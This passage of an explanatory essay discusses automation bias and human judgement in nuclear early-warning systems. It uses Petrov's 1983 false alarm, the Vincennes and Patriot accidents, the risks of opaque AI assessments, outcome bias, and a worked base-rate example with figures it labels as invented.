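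Petrov's data was wrong and did not match what he expected, while the Vincennes crew expected an attack despite having correct data. In both cases, people trusted their expectations over the computer display. A rule that officers should trust their own judgement over the machine would have helped in 1983 but not in 1988. These expectations came largely from the circumstances. Petrov was not under fire and had no particular reason to expect an attack that night.

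Crews have also made the opposite mistake and trusted a system that was wrong. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 that killed three people after the Patriot air-defence system's automatic tracking and identification failed. The crews' established practice was to rely on the system's automatic settings.

The Vincennes disaster, one of the worst failures of expert intuition, led the US Navy to start a research programme on decision-making under stress. According to Kahneman and Klein, it also helped bring together the researchers who study how experts decide in real situations. This became Klein's field, which is known for admiring expert intuition.

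### A person in the loop

Many governments and researchers want a human in the loop of any nuclear decision, so that a person assesses the machine's output before anyone acts on it. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, Podvig argues that this guarantees little. His example is the American officers of June 1980, who gave a lot of weight to a display that their own sensors contradicted.

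He asks the reader to imagine that the display had shown a sophisticated AI's overall assessment instead of the erratic missile counts of 1980, which were at least easy to question. Calling NORAD might not have resolved the doubt, because the people there might not have known how the AI reached its assessment either.

An opaque assessment would also have made Petrov's own reasoning harder. He could see that the system had reported five missiles, and he could ask what the visual operators saw. If his screen had shown only "attack, 97 percent", he could not have told whether the program had already allowed for the small number of missiles. Lowering the figure himself would have risked counting that evidence twice, and leaving it alone would have risked ignoring his best evidence. He could still have distrusted the program in general, but he could not have decided how much.

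This is an argument against opaque displays more than against AI. A program could list the sensors that had detected something, the number of missiles and the allowance it had made for each. Podvig himself suspects that AI may differ from older technology only in degree. He thinks the design of the command network and the assumptions behind it matter more. If the procedures are based on the assumption that the enemy could attack at any minute, officers will absorb it, and their judgement will be less independent than it looks.

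In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) had a similar worry that opaque warning systems could lead people to surrender their judgement in a crisis, but they also thought that automation, used well, could prevent accidents and give leaders more time. They point out that nuclear forces have used simpler automation for decades, in which programs follow rules written by people. Such programs often fail in situations the rules do not cover, as the Soviet software seems to have done with sunlight on clouds. Neural networks learn from data instead, but someone who manipulates their input can make them give a wrong answer with high confidence, so a "highest" rating from a modern system could also be misleading.

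Improving an automated system can make its remaining errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Petrov had the advantage of working with a system he considered "raw". An officer whose system had worked perfectly for twenty years would have less reason to doubt it and less practice doubting it.

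However, a better system can still be safer. Suppose the old system raises 100 false alarms and officers catch 90 of them, so that ten get through. If a new system raises only ten, at most ten can get through, even if the officers catch none. The new system loses some of this advantage if people trust it more and therefore act on its warnings faster.

### Judging a decision by its result

In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the person knew when making it. Participants in their research rated a doctor's decision to operate on a heart patient more highly if the patient survived than if he died, although the doctor had the same information in both cases.

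A good result can be evidence of good judgement when we don't know what the person knew. If a surgeon's patients keep surviving, her judgement is probably good. But we learn very little from one success, especially when we already know most of the evidence the person had.

Outcome bias can also affect the decision-maker's own memory. Once Petrov knew that the alarm was false, the reasons for doubting it would naturally have seemed stronger. The investigators' complaint that he failed to keep the logbook may have been petty or even malicious, but notes made during the alarm could have recorded what he thought before he knew the outcome.

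Philosophers distinguish a true belief from a belief formed in a reliable way. If you glance at a stopped clock when it happens to be right, you will have a true belief about the time, but you would have believed the same thing had you looked an hour later. Whether Petrov's way of judging was reliable depends on what it would have led him to say on other nights.

Suppose he always called an alarm false when it showed five missiles and the visual operators saw none. The invented figures from the worked example give the following results over ten million nights:

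| | False alarms | Real attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms of any size | 10,000 | 950 |
| Alarms showing five missiles | 5,000 | 19 |
| Five missiles, and the operators see none | 4,900 | about 6 |

An officer who called every warning a false alarm would be right about 99.9 percent of the time without examining any evidence, mainly because attacks are so rare. If an attack were 100 times as likely, as it might be in a severe crisis, he would be wrong about one time in nine.

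The bottom right cell contains the real five-missile attacks that Petrov would have dismissed. He would have had the same siren, "highest" rating and doubts about the software as on 26 September, and the same belief that nobody starts a war with five missiles. Only the visual operators could have given him different information. In the worked example they would see a real attack 70 percent of the time, and he might then have confirmed it. In the other 30 percent, he could not have distinguished the attack from the false alarm, and would have told headquarters that the system had malfunctioned.

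Petrov might have dismissed even more of these attacks. If he relied on the number of missiles as heavily as he later said, he might have thought the operators were wrong too.

If the attack had been real, people would probably remember Petrov much as they remember Kermit Tyler, the lieutenant who said not to worry about the aircraft approaching Pearl Harbor. Historians would point out that American policy had included limited nuclear strikes for nine years, that Petrov's crew had found no fault and that he had broken the protocol, all of which was true even though he judged the alarm correctly.

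He was also lucky in the kind of false alarm he got. If sunlight on the clouds over Montana had produced 300 flashes instead of five, his best argument for a false alarm would have become an argument for an attack, and the same reasoning might have led him to confirm an attack that was not happening. He did not control the number of flashes, but he still deserves some credit for noticing that five was strangely few for an attack.

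According to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*, Petrov said in 2004 that foreigners exaggerated his heroism and that he had been "in the right place at the right moment". The article also quotes General George Butler, who took over Strategic Air Command in 1991, as attributing the world's escape from nuclear war to "some combination of skill, luck and divine intervention".

But Petrov did think it mattered who was on duty. He told the BBC that "they were lucky it was me on shift that night", and believed that any of his colleagues, as professional soldiers, would have raised the alarm.

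Some evidence supports this. The protocol required Petrov's colleagues to follow the computer, and the students in Skitka's experiments followed wrong instructions even when they could see the correct information. But nearly all the Soviet command centres that received the mistaken alert order of the mid-1970s ignored it. The West Point cadets, who were training to be professional soldiers, were also less likely than civilians to follow wrong advice. They were Americans looking at pictures of aircraft in the 21st century, so their results are limited evidence about Petrov's colleagues, but they weaken the assumption that a military education makes people obey machines.

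Petrov's claim is untested, because none of those colleagues faced the alarm as duty officer and no published account includes their view of what they would have done. The Soviet Union could have tested it by showing other crews the same five launches in an exercise without telling them that the missiles were simulated. But a training run had caused the false alarm of January 1978, so commanders would have had good reason not to hold such an exercise.
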